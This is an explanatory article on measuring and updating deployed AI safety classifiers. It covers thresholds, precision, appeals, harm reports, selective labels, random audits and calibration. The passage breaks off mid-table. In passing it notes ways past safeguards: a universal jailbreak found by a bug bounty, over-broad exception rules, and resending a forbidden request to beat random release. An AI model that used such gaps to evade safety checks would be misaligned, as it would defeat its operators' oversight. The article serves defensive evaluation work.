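# Updating deployed AI safety classifiers from appeals and harm reports

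## How a safety classifier works and how its mistakes are reported

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores content, or a request to an AI model, for harm and triggers an action when the score is high enough. Social platforms run classifiers on posts, images and videos because users upload far more than human reviewers could check. Companies that offer AI models run classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers, mainly to keep the model from helping with weapons, computer intrusion and similar harms. A classifier's operator is the company or team that runs it and can change it.

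Classifiers make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive occurs when the classifier acts on permitted content or a permitted request. A missed harm, or false negative, occurs when it lets something harmful through. Operators learn of false positives mainly from people who say the classifier wrongly blocked them, and of missed harms mainly from people who encountered the harm. Neither set of reports is a representative sample of the classifier's mistakes, yet operators rely on both when they change a system that also handles everyone else's posts and requests.

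### From a score to an action

Most classifiers output a numerical score. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) gives the example of a hate-speech classifier that scores posts from 0 to 1 based on the model's confidence that they are hate speech. The operator picks a threshold, the score at or above which the classifier acts. One classifier can have several thresholds. In TSPA's example, the system removes posts that score over 0.99 and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review. A very high threshold catches only the posts the model is surest about and misses a lot of real hate speech. A lower one catches more hate speech, but also more posts that merely resemble it. The threshold is only the most visible tradeoff. In *Automated Content Moderation*, a Stanford primer, Keller (2022) stresses that a classifier's performance depends heavily on tradeoffs that platforms make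 at several stages of design and deployment.

A classifier in front of an AI model is one of several safeguards. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains its models to decline certain requests and also uses separate safety classifiers and detection after the fact. When a user gets no answer, either the model or a classifier may be responsible, and changing the classifier helps only if the classifier was. The classifier may also have reacted to something the user never wrote. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for two of the company's Claude models, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files.

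Running a large classifier over every exchange takes a lot of computation, so operators often put a lighter one in front of it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at Anthropic. A probe, which is a small calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes, scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier, and the system refuses only if a weighted combination of the two scores is too high. They ran the system on live traffic for a month without acting on its output. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges would have gone through without the user noticing. A false alarm at the first stage only uses extra computing time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a variant with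 two thresholds, where the model that needs more computation checks only the exchanges with uncertain scores between them.

The action taken above the final threshold varies. A platform may remove a post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a reviewer. An AI company may refuse the request or send it to a less capable model, called a fallback. Anthropic uses a fallback for most requests that its Fable 5 classifiers flag. Some actions apply to the whole account. If an account sends many requests about biology or cybersecurity that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on all of that account's requests, including those on other subjects. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy and warns business customers when violations across their whole account pass certain levels.

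An outcome can be wrong even when the classifier's score is right. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* adds two kinds of error to false positives and false negatives. In the first, the system takes the wrong action or cites the wrong policy. In the second, the decision is right on the information available, but a technical fault causes a problem afterwards. In March 2021 a bug at Twitter suspended people for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis". Nobody outside the company knows exactly which automation failed, and a complaint from a suspended user would not have revealed it.

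### A million requests

Suppose an AI company receives 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Its classifier blocks 900 of the harmful ones and misses 100. It also blocks 2,000 permitted requests.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 2,000 | 997,000 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,900 | 997,100 | 1,000,000 |

Three measures come out of this table, and they differ in what they divide by.

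- Recall is the share of all harmful requests that the classifier caught: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of all permitted requests that it blocked: 2,000 / 999,000, or about 0.2%.
- Precision is the share of its blocks that were correct: 900 / 2,900, or about 31%.

So the classifier blocks about 1 in 500 permitted requests, but more than two-thirds of the requests it blocks should have been allowed. Both rates come from the same 2,000 errors, so an operator could accurately quote the first and an angry user the second.

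The low precision does not mean that the classifier is bad at telling the two kinds of request apart. It is about 450 times more likely to block a harmful request than a permitted one (90% against 0.2%). But there are 999 permitted requests for every harmful one, and 999 outweighs 450. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

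With R and F held fixed, precision rises and falls with p. If 1% of requests were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same classifier would have a precision of about 82%. At 0.01%, it would be about 4%. Better recall would barely raise precision. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful requests and still blocked 2,000 permitted ones would reach only 33%. The operator would have to cut wrong blocks from 2,000 to 900 to make half of all blocks correct at the present recall.

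*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) works through a similar case for a system that interrupts calls from impersonators. In its example, 0.1% of 100,000 interactions are attacks, and the defence stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of honest calls alone. It therefore stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 honest calls, for a precision of 8.3%. Leaving 99.9% of honest calls alone would raise precision to 47.4%. The paper adds two cautions that also apply to the million requests. First, operators rarely know exactly how common harm is, so they should calculate precision for a range of values. Second, whether a given precision is acceptable depends on how much an intervention burdens the person and what it prevents. A callback before a large bank transfer can justify more false alarms than a block on routine calls. By the same reasoning, a 31% precision that might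 be tolerable for a brief extra check would be much too low for account bans.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is nearly useless here. The example classifier scores 99.79%, but one that blocked nothing would score 99.9%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when most records are harmless, correct negatives can keep accuracy high even if a guardrail misses substantial risk.

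Published rates also need careful reading. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is the share of all queries their system flagged, including correct flags, but Anthropic's public summary presents the same number as a refusal rate on harmless queries. In the example, the classifier flags 0.29% of all queries and 0.2% of harmless ones. The gap is small, but the share of all queries flagged cannot alone show how many flags were correct.

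An operator sees only the bottom row of the table above, 2,900 requests blocked and 997,100 let through, and doesn't know how many in each group were harmful. Reviewing a few hundred random blocks would give a fair idea of precision. Finding the misses is much harder, because only about 1 in 10,000 of the requests let through was harmful, so a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 10,000 of them to find one. This is a large part of why operators depend on people to report the misses.

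### How complaints reach the operator

An appeal is a user's request to reverse an action against their content, request or account. The simplest channel is a contact form or an email address. TSPA's *User Appeals* describes how larger platforms put an appeal link in the violation notice, so that each appeal is tied to the decision it disputes. A single "Appeal" button draws many people with little chance of success, while a longer form deters people who don't think the matter is worth the trouble. Some platforms also take "disagreement reports", which record an objection without any promise to review the case. Businesses appeal through their account managers, and a few cases reach the company through the press.

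AI companies have similar channels, though several only collect feedback and cannot reverse a decision. OpenAI offers a thumbs-down button on individual responses and tells users that it helps improve the system but does not immediately lift the extra checks on an account. Users whose legitimate requests OpenAI keeps blocking can write to support, ideally with the exact message, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. In a June 2026 statement, reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic directed users to a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down on the fallback answer, and an appeal form for software developers' requests. Banned users have a separate appeal form, which they can reach only after logging in to the banned account, and members of a suspended organisation can ask for a review.

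A harm report is a notice from a user, researcher, customer or authority that something harmful got through. On social platforms, most begin as a flag on a post, and some platforms let the person who flagged it object if nothing happens. Companies also pay outsiders to look for gaps, which the software industry calls a bug bounty. Anthropic's bounty on its first generation of these classifiers turned up one universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards that works across many questions. Business customers also complain. Microsoft, which sells a content classifier to other companies, asks them to send its support team the content, its context and the settings they have already tried.

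The last route is an investigation after something has gone badly wrong. TSPA recommends finding out when the problem began, listing the teams, systems or recent launches that could have caused it, and confirming one cause before fixing anything. These investigations sometimes show that users had already reported the problem. In 2017, users of the forum site Reddit collected YouTube videos that put familiar children's characters into violent and sexual scenes. The writer James Bridle then published an essay about the videos, and news outlets covered them. One of the channels involved, Toy Freaks, was among the 100 most viewed on YouTube. YouTube removed it after the coverage, but several users said they had reported it before and nothing had happened.

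### What the operator can change

Microsoft tells its customers to first confirm that the classifier made an error by comparing the flagged content with the written definitions of each category. An operator can then change five things, listed here roughly from quickest to slowest.

The threshold is a single number that can be changed in minutes. Changing it helps when a classifier is too strict or too lax across the board, but reducing one type of error always increases the other. Suppose that a higher threshold in the million-request example halved the wrong blocks to 1,000 but let through 50 of the 900 harmful requests previously caught. Precision would rise from 31% to 46%, and missed harms would rise from 100 to 150. Operators often start by limiting false positives. In many of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of a public collection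 of chatbot conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic started by limiting missed harms instead. It called the original safeguards "deliberately conservative" in a guide for developers and accepted that they would sometimes stop harmless technical work.

An exception rule or a stored case handles one recurring item without changing the rest of the classifier. It can allow a phrase that was wrongly blocked, or block known material, as OpenAI (2025) does with lists of child sexual abuse material from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Because a rule matches form and ignores meaning, it can block harmless items. In 2019, the ride-hailing company Lyft stopped people from signing up under their real names because the names contained banned strings of letters. An exception that is too broad can also let anyone who discovers it get harmful material past the classifier.

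Sometimes the classifier correctly follows its policy, the written account of what it allows, and the policy itself is the problem. The operator then has to rewrite the policy. Anthropic generates training examples for its classifiers from such a document, whose rules allow help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Changing the rules can resolve many similar complaints at once, but it also affects cases that nobody complained about, and the operator still has to retrain the classifier on the new wording. Policy changes also make appeal records harder to interpret. Platforms usually judge an appeal by the rules in force when it arrives, so a policy change can produce a burst of reversals even though the classifier has become no worse.

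Retraining changes the training data and the weights, which are the internal numbers a model learns from that data. It is the only one of these changes that can teach the classifier a distinction it could not previously make. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a conversation to a weaker model. Adding examples of harmless biology questions to the training data would be a better fix than making the classifier less sensitive to all of biology. Retraining is also unavoidable in the long run because spam and hate speech keep changing. The danger is that the new labels may be unreliable. TSPA considers trained moderators the most reliable source of labels and user reports less reliable, partly because people have used false reports to harass others. A classifier that is biased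 against some kind of content also sends more of it to review, and the resulting labels can make the next version more confident in the same bias.

Finally, the operator can leave the classifier as it is and change who is exempt from it. This suits cases in which the text of a request doesn't show whether it is harmful, since a security engineer testing a company's defences and an attacker targeting the same network may type the same words. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Vetted security workers meet fewer classifier refusals, but the company still blocks such things as credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Vetting takes time, and it moves the risk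 from the request to the account, which someone can steal or misuse, so OpenAI requires stronger login protection from the people it approves. A student or hobbyist who cannot qualify still meets the same blocks as before.

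## What appeals and harm reports reveal and what they hide

An operator that relies on appeals and harm reports gets feedback on only a few of its classifier's decisions. Researchers call such data selective labels. The label, or true answer, is available for only some cases, and an earlier decision helped determine which ones.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), use the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases them. Judges try to release the safer defendants, so a risk model that looks accurate on released people might do much worse on those who were detained. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. If only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease, estimates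 of a cheaper test's accuracy can be badly wrong.

Selective labels cause the most trouble when an operator wants to become more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company had repayment records for every loan its officers had approved, so he could check the model where it was stricter than they were. He could not check it where it would have approved loans the officers had refused, because those loans were never made and had no repayment records.

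Complaints about false positives push a safety classifier in that same direction. In the million-request example, the higher threshold considered earlier would release 1,050 of the 2,900 blocked requests, and 50 of those released would be harmful. Before anyone reads them, the operator knows only that the change will add between 0 and 1,050 harmful requests that the classifier misses. D'Amour explains that the width of such a range is proportional to the share of cases that the current system refuses and the new one would accept.

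A lender's accounts show when a borrower defaults, but a harmful answer from an AI model may leave no trace, which puts a safety operator at a disadvantage. Blocked posts and requests still exist, however, so a reviewer can read them.

### Gmail's two buttons

*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) is a short, early insider account of email abuse at Google. Gmail's filter relied heavily on two buttons, "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Users pressed them only when the filter had made a mistake, because nobody bothers to confirm that an ordinary email belongs in the inbox. The engineers therefore had to pick examples of correct decisions from mail that no user had labelled.

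Treating unreported mail as good mail caused trouble whenever a new spam campaign began. Suppose a campaign reaches 10,000 inboxes and 40% of the recipients report it. The other 6,000 copies look like good mail that nobody complained about. If they enter the training data as good mail, the next version of the filter gets more examples of the campaign labeled good than labeled spam, which pushes it toward letting the campaign through.

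False positives were even harder, because many users rarely opened their spam folder. Sorting the folder by score would have encouraged people to look for mistakes, but it would also have helped spammers, who regularly test whether their messages arrive. Google used rules of thumb to choose training messages, along with methods that learn from a few labelled messages and many unlabelled ones. The paper doesn't report how well this worked.

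Taylor and colleagues cite how rarely users check their spam folder as proof of the filter's high precision. This is weak evidence, because users don't check the folder if they trust the filter or have forgotten that the folder exists. Two pages later, the paper treats the same habit as a problem.

### Apple tasting

*Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) models one-sided feedback mathematically. A learner sees apples one at a time and decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In the usual model of learning from a stream of examples, by contrast, the learner sees the right answer after every guess. For a spam filter or a safety classifier, letting an item through corresponds to tasting.

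Their solution starts with an ordinary learner, one designed to get feedback every time, and randomly accepts some of the items that it would reject. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, a later paper that shares the title, restate the guarantee. Say that with full feedback the ordinary learner would wrongly accept at most B bad items and wrongly reject at most G good ones. Over T items, the converted learner then makes on average at most

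B + 2√(TG)

mistakes.

A simplified version, in which the learner accepts a fixed random fraction p of the items it would otherwise reject, shows where the square root comes from. These experiments cause at most pT mistakes. Each wrong belief about a good kind of item lasts until an experiment exposes it, which takes about 1/p wrong rejections, so G such beliefs cause about G/p mistakes. The total, pT + G/p, is smallest when p = √(G/T), where it equals 2√(TG). With a million items and G = 10, the best p is about 0.3%, and the bound is about 6,300 mistakes plus B. With full feedback, the learner would wrongly reject at most 10 good items.

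Raman and colleagues prove that as T grows, the number of mistakes under apple tasting either stays below a fixed limit, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T. The √T pattern does not occur with full feedback, and two of their examples show why it occurs under apple tasting. If every kind of item is good except one, a learner that accepts everything finds the bad kind after a single mistake. If every kind is bad except one, a learner that rejects everything never finds the good kind, so to find it, a learner has to keep accepting items that are probably bad. By this reasoning, an operator that starts out very strict, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, has the harder learning problem, because its most common mistakes are the ones that stay hidden. Appeals make the problem somewhat easier because they provide a little feedback about rejections, while the model assumes there is none.

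Later work by Raman and colleagues shows that learning remains possible when some labels are wrong, with roughly √T more mistakes than the best available rule would make. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) prove that when some rule fits the data perfectly, anything a learner can learn with random experiments it can also learn without randomness, though their bound is slightly worse. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose the order of the items, much as an operator can with a stored backlog. This adds a fourth pattern, in which mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of items.

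A learner that never experiments can keep a wrong estimate permanently. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, study a "greedy" learner, which retrains on every label it receives but accepts only items it currently scores above a cutoff. In their construction, one kind of item makes up a tenth of the traffic and shares no features with the rest. Its true value is slightly above the cutoff, so a few unlucky early labels can push the estimate below it. The learner then rejects every such item and receives no more labels that could correct the estimate. They suggest this can happen to a subgroup of people who have little in common with everyone else. Their remedy is to accept an item whenever its score could plausibly be above the cutoff, given how few similar items the learner has seen.

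The theorems show that, in the worst case, a classifier can keep wrongly blocking some group forever, and that retraining on the feedback it happens to receive won't necessarily fix this. They don't show how often this happens in practice. Sculley (2007) tested the apple-tasting conversion on spam filtering and found that it could request more labels than it needed. According to Jiang and colleagues, a simple greedy strategy did better in that study. A likely reason is that real emails overlap a lot, so labels for one kind help correct mistakes about another.

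A platform can also lack information about the posts it doesn't flag. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, apply the model to companies that look for credit card fraud, where staff learn right away whether a transaction is fraudulent only if they investigate it. Similarly, a platform that sends every flagged post to a reviewer has good information about those posts and very little about the rest.

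### What an overturn rate measures

An operator that doesn't review its blocks can still calculate the overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed. Suppose 5% of wrongly blocked users appeal, 1% of rightly blocked users do, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly, which real reviewers don't. The 2,000 wrong blocks then lead to 100 appeals, and the 900 right ones lead to 9. The overturn rate is 100 / 109, or 92%, although only 69% of the blocks were wrong.

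Suppose users learn that appealing is free and sometimes works, and 20% of rightly blocked users start to appeal. They file 180 appeals instead of 9, and the overturn rate falls to 100 / 280, or 36%. The classifier has not changed, but someone watching only the overturn rate would conclude that it had improved enormously.

In general, let w be the share of blocks that were wrong, a the share of wrongly blocked users who appeal, and b the share of rightly blocked users who appeal. Then

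overturn rate = wa / (wa + (1 − w)b).

The overturn rate equals w only if a = b. The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an appeal succeeds equal the odds that a block was wrong, multiplied by a/b. The example has 2,000 wrong blocks and 900 right ones, so the odds that a block was wrong are about 2.2 to 1. If a/b is 5, the odds that an appeal succeeds are about 11 to 1, which gives the 92% overturn rate. If a/b is 1/4, they are about 0.56 to 1, which gives the 36% rate.

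Because the operator doesn't know a/b, one overturn rate is compatible with very different classifiers. Here is what an overturn rate of 50% would mean under three assumptions:

| Wrongly blocked users appeal | Share of all blocks that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 times as often as rightly blocked users | 17% |
| equally often | 50% |
| a quarter as often | 80% |

Collecting more appeals doesn't help if the same kinds of people keep filing them. Without any assumption about the people who didn't appeal, the first 109 appeals show only that at least 100 blocks were wrong and at least 9 were right, so the share of wrong blocks could be anything from 3% to nearly 100%.

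The overturn rate may change little even when the classifier improves. If the operator halved its wrong blocks to 1,000, and people still appealed 5% of wrong blocks and 1% of correct ones, the overturn rate would only fall from 92% to 85%. The number of successful appeals would fall from 100 to 50, which reflects the improvement much better, but only while the 5% holds. A more visible appeal button could double that number even if wrong blocks stayed the same.

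Appeals are better evidence that a type of mistake exists than of how common it is. If a reviewer correctly grants even one appeal over a harmless chemistry question, the operator learns of a mistake it can look for elsewhere.

### What harm reports leave out

Harm reports distort recall in a similar way. Suppose people report 20 of the 100 misses. An operator that knew about its 900 correct blocks and counted only the reported misses would estimate the classifier's recall at 900 / 920, or 98%, when it is really 90%. If a better reporting form brought in 40 of the misses, the estimate would drop to 96%, making the classifier look worse even though the estimate was closer to the true figure.

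*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the image-sharing platform Pinterest, gives several reasons not to rely on user reports: people under-report many harms, rare categories produce too few reports to track, and some users don't report content they were looking for. For an AI model, this last reason may matter most. Someone who gets instructions for a weapon out of a chatbot probably wanted them, and the victims, if there are any, may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Pinterest instead measures the share of all views that go to content breaking each policy. Across policies, this share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

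### Auditing the blocks

A random audit lets chance decide which cases get a label, so it doesn't matter who feels like complaining. If reviewers check 400 of the 2,900 blocks, chosen at random, their estimate of the share that were wrong will land within about 4.5 percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20:

1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 400) ≈ 0.045.

This margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of blocks, so 400 reviews would give almost the same margin for 2.9 million blocks. Halving the margin takes about four times as many reviews. Breaking the result down by subject also takes more reviews, because each subject has only part of the sample. If only 40 of the 400 blocks concern biology, the margin for biology alone is about 14 points.

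The audit also makes the appeals more useful. If it shows that the operator wrongly blocked about 2,000 people, then 100 successful appeals mean that about 5% of them appealed successfully. By repeating the audit each month, the operator can tell whether a jump in successful appeals comes from the classifier wrongly blocking more people or from a larger share of those people appealing.

### Auditing what got through

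The same method fails on the allowed requests because misses are so rare among them. Even if reviewers check 10,000 allowed requests at random, they will find no misses 37% of the time. The operator can then be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 300 misses in total, so recall could be as low as 75%.

The usual remedy is to sample more heavily where the classifier's score suggests trouble and then correct for having done so. The correction is called inverse-probability weighting. If an item had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, it counts as two items, and if it had a 1 in 200 chance, it counts as 200. Suppose that 80 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 allowed requests that scored just below the threshold, and that the operator splits its 10,000 reviews evenly:

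| Score | Requests | Misses | Reviews | Weight | Average misses found | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Lower | 987,100 | 20 | 5,000 | 197 | 0.1 | 20 |

For the same amount of work, reviewers now find about 40 misses instead of one, and the weighted estimate is right on average. An operator that left out the weights would see 40 misses in 10,000 reviews and wrongly conclude that about 4,000 harmful requests had got through.

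Individual audits vary widely around that average, though. In about nine audits out of ten, the lower group yields no misses and the estimate comes out near 80. In most of the others, it yields one miss, which counts as 197, and the estimate rises to about 277. Even after finding no misses in the lower group, the operator can't rule out nearly 600 there. So sampling by score is very good at finding harm that the classifier almost caught, but poor at finding harm that it confidently scored as harmless. The operator can't skip the low scores, either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. Harm reports are most valuable for low-scoring content, because one credible report of a miss there can reveal a gap that an audit of this size would probably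 not find.

Pinterest runs a daily audit of this kind. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that every item has some chance. Dobi and colleagues report that the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11 times as large as when selection depended on views alone. In a simulation, they found that giving the score more weight by raising it to the fourth power made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide. When they made the simulated score less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the margin of error grew by up to 63%.

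The labels can also introduce bias. Pinterest has a language model label most of the sample, and Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of content is violating and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it counts aren't real. In the million-request example, misses are only about 0.01% of what got through, so the same labeller would raise about ten false alarms for every real miss. Having people check every flagged item solves most of this problem and takes little work, at about 11 items per 10,000, but it can't recover misses that the labeller didn't flag.

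### Letting some blocked items through

Payment companies have gone further and deliberately let through a few transactions that their models would block. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) explains why the payment company Stripe did so. A fraud model gets its labels when cardholders dispute charges, often weeks later, and nobody disputes a blocked payment. When Stripe retrained its model after a year, the new version performed noticeably worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the old model having blocked payments all year, which altered the records the new one was trained on. Fraudsters had also adapted, but Manapat considered that effect too small to explain the drop.

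In the simplest version of the remedy, the company lets through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the threshold. The company lets 5,000 of those through and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so the 4,000 frauds imply 80,000 in total there. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. The company also gives the payments it let through a weight of 20 when it retrains the model. When a shop complains that the system is blocking good customers and asks for a higher threshold, the company can estimate the effect from records it already has.

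A better version lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is unsure, and very few of the highest-scoring ones. Manapat imagines a risk team that sets a budget of $10,000 a month for fraud that the company knowingly allows. The drawback is that the resulting measures are unstable. If the company lets through 1 in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one counts as 10,000. Stripe's measures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. Manapat also recommends allowing or blocking a whole checkout session together, because a fraudster whose card fails will try again.

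If the operator of a safety classifier released 5% of blocked requests in the million-request example, 145 would get through, 100 of them permitted and 45 harmful. That might be acceptable for spam or mild rudeness. But a fraud team can put a dollar figure on its losses and repay them, and nobody can do that for child sexual abuse material or working instructions for a biological weapon. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) makes the more general moral objection that it can be repugnant to harm someone today so that hypothetical people may benefit later. A practical objection is that if the operator drew a fresh random number for every request, an attacker who sent the same forbidden request 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

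An operator can often get a label for a blocked item without releasing it. In the moderation pipeline that *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) describes, the system either removes a post or asks a moderator to label it, so it can learn from a doubtful post without first showing it to the public. An AI company can also have the model answer a blocked request in isolation and show the result only to a reviewer. The reviewer would learn whether the model would have refused anyway, but not who was asking, which can determine whether a cybersecurity request is harmful.

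Reviewers' time is the main limit on offline review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. Platforms therefore tend to send reviewers borderline posts, where a human is most likely to change the outcome. The paper shows that this can neglect the value of a label for future decisions. Setting aside a fixed team to label posts for training can waste capacity when traffic fluctuates. The paper's algorithm instead moves a post to the front of the review queue when its label would help enough with later posts, and allows only one such post in the queue at a time.

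For severe, rare harms, even a large offline audit may contain no misses. Operators can then use red-team items, which are test requests written by people trying to get past the classifier. Operators know the right answer to each item in advance and can run the items without exposing anyone to harm. These items can also reveal harmful requests that the classifier confidently gives low scores, which sampling by score tends to miss. If the classifier stops 180 of 200 red-team items, its recall on them is 90%. Its recall on real traffic could be higher or lower, because the items are not a random sample of that traffic.

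## Setting a threshold and keeping it right as traffic changes

Even if an operator knew exactly how many mistakes its classifier makes, it would still have to decide how many wrong blocks and how many missed harms to accept. That depends on how bad one is compared with the other.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a missed harm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request then costs (1 − p)C_FP on average, and allowing it costs pC_FN. Blocking is at least as good as allowing when (1 − p)C_FP ≤ pC_FN, which rearranges to

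p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The operator should block a request with a 1% chance of being harmful, even though 99 out of 100 such requests are fine. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5.

Operators can use the same estimates of harm to decide whether a proposed change is worthwhile. In the million-request example, the higher threshold would avoid 1,000 wrong blocks and add 50 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 20 times as harmful as a wrong block. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the total harm, measured in wrong blocks, would rise from 11,900 to 15,850.

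Choosing the costs is harder than doing the algebra. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people often measure them from inconsistent baselines. For example, an operator counts the same help twice if it treats losing that help as a cost of blocking and providing it as a benefit of allowing.

Mistakes also do more harm on some items than on others. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a good one earns 2%, refusing a good one costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment when fraud is at least about 40% likely, and a $1,000 payment when it is at least about 4% likely. By the same logic, a classifier for weapons instructions needs a much lower threshold than one for insults.

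The best classifier can depend on how much weight misses and false flags are given. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated safety classifiers (guards) on about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. Among the general-purpose models, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but wrongly flagged only 10% of harmless ones. It had the lowest weighted error when at most 5% of content was harmful and both errors counted equally. Counting a miss ten times as heavily favoured models that missed fewer harmful items.

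### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score isn't necessarily a probability just because it falls between 0 and 1. A classifier is calibrated if about 20% of the items it scores near 0.2 are harmful, about 1% of those it scores near 0.01, and so on.

All six of Hu's general-purpose models were overconfident, meaning their scores were too close to 0 or 1. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant. The best constant ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model. Dividing by 2.7 turns a raw score of 0.99 into 0.85 and a raw score of 0.01 into 0.15. So on a mix of items like Hu's, an operator that applied the 0.01 threshold to raw scores would let through some items with a 15% chance of being harmful. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a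 factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits two constants, A and B, to labelled items:

log-odds of harm = A × score + B.

The extra constant lets the operator shift the whole curve up or down as well as stretch it. Isotonic regression assumes only that harm never becomes less likely as the score rises. Suppose reviewers check 200 requests in each of three neighbouring score bands and find 4, 10 and 8 harmful ones, or 2%, 5% and 4%. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them into one band at 18 / 400 = 4.5%. Isotonic regression can fit a rising curve of any shape, but with few labels its steps mostly reflect chance. Platt scaling works better with few labels but fits badly if the true curve has a different shape from the one it assumes.

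The labels should come from a random audit, which can cover some score bands more heavily than others. Setting a very low threshold takes a lot of labels. If reviewers find 10 harmful requests among 1,000 that scored near the threshold, the true harmful share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

A correction fitted on one kind of content may work less well on another. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested this by fitting a temperature on one small test set and applying it to all the others. This helped most when guards judged a model's answers, but a different correction usually worked better for users' prompts.

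Temperature scaling and Platt scaling don't change the order of the items, so they can put the threshold in the right place but can't make the classifier better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. In Hu's main ranking, OLMo had the smallest calibration error but the highest miss rate. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers tested but gave less reliable probabilities.

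If a classifier ranks items well but its probabilities are badly calibrated, the operator can choose a threshold without using the probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes a method that tries many thresholds on labelled items and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The operator has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the traffic change.

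### A curve fitted to appeals

Appeals are a convenient source of labels because, as TSPA points out, reviewers have to decide them anyway. But unequal appeal rates distort a calibration curve built from them, just as they distort an overturn rate. The table shows the share of appealed blocks that would be harmful in each of three score bands, using the appeal rates from the earlier example and assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

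| Harmful share of all blocks in the band | Harmful share of appeals if 5% of wrongly and 1% of rightly blocked users appeal | Harmful share of appeals if 5% of wrongly and 20% of rightly blocked users appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 50% |
| 40% | 12% | 73% |
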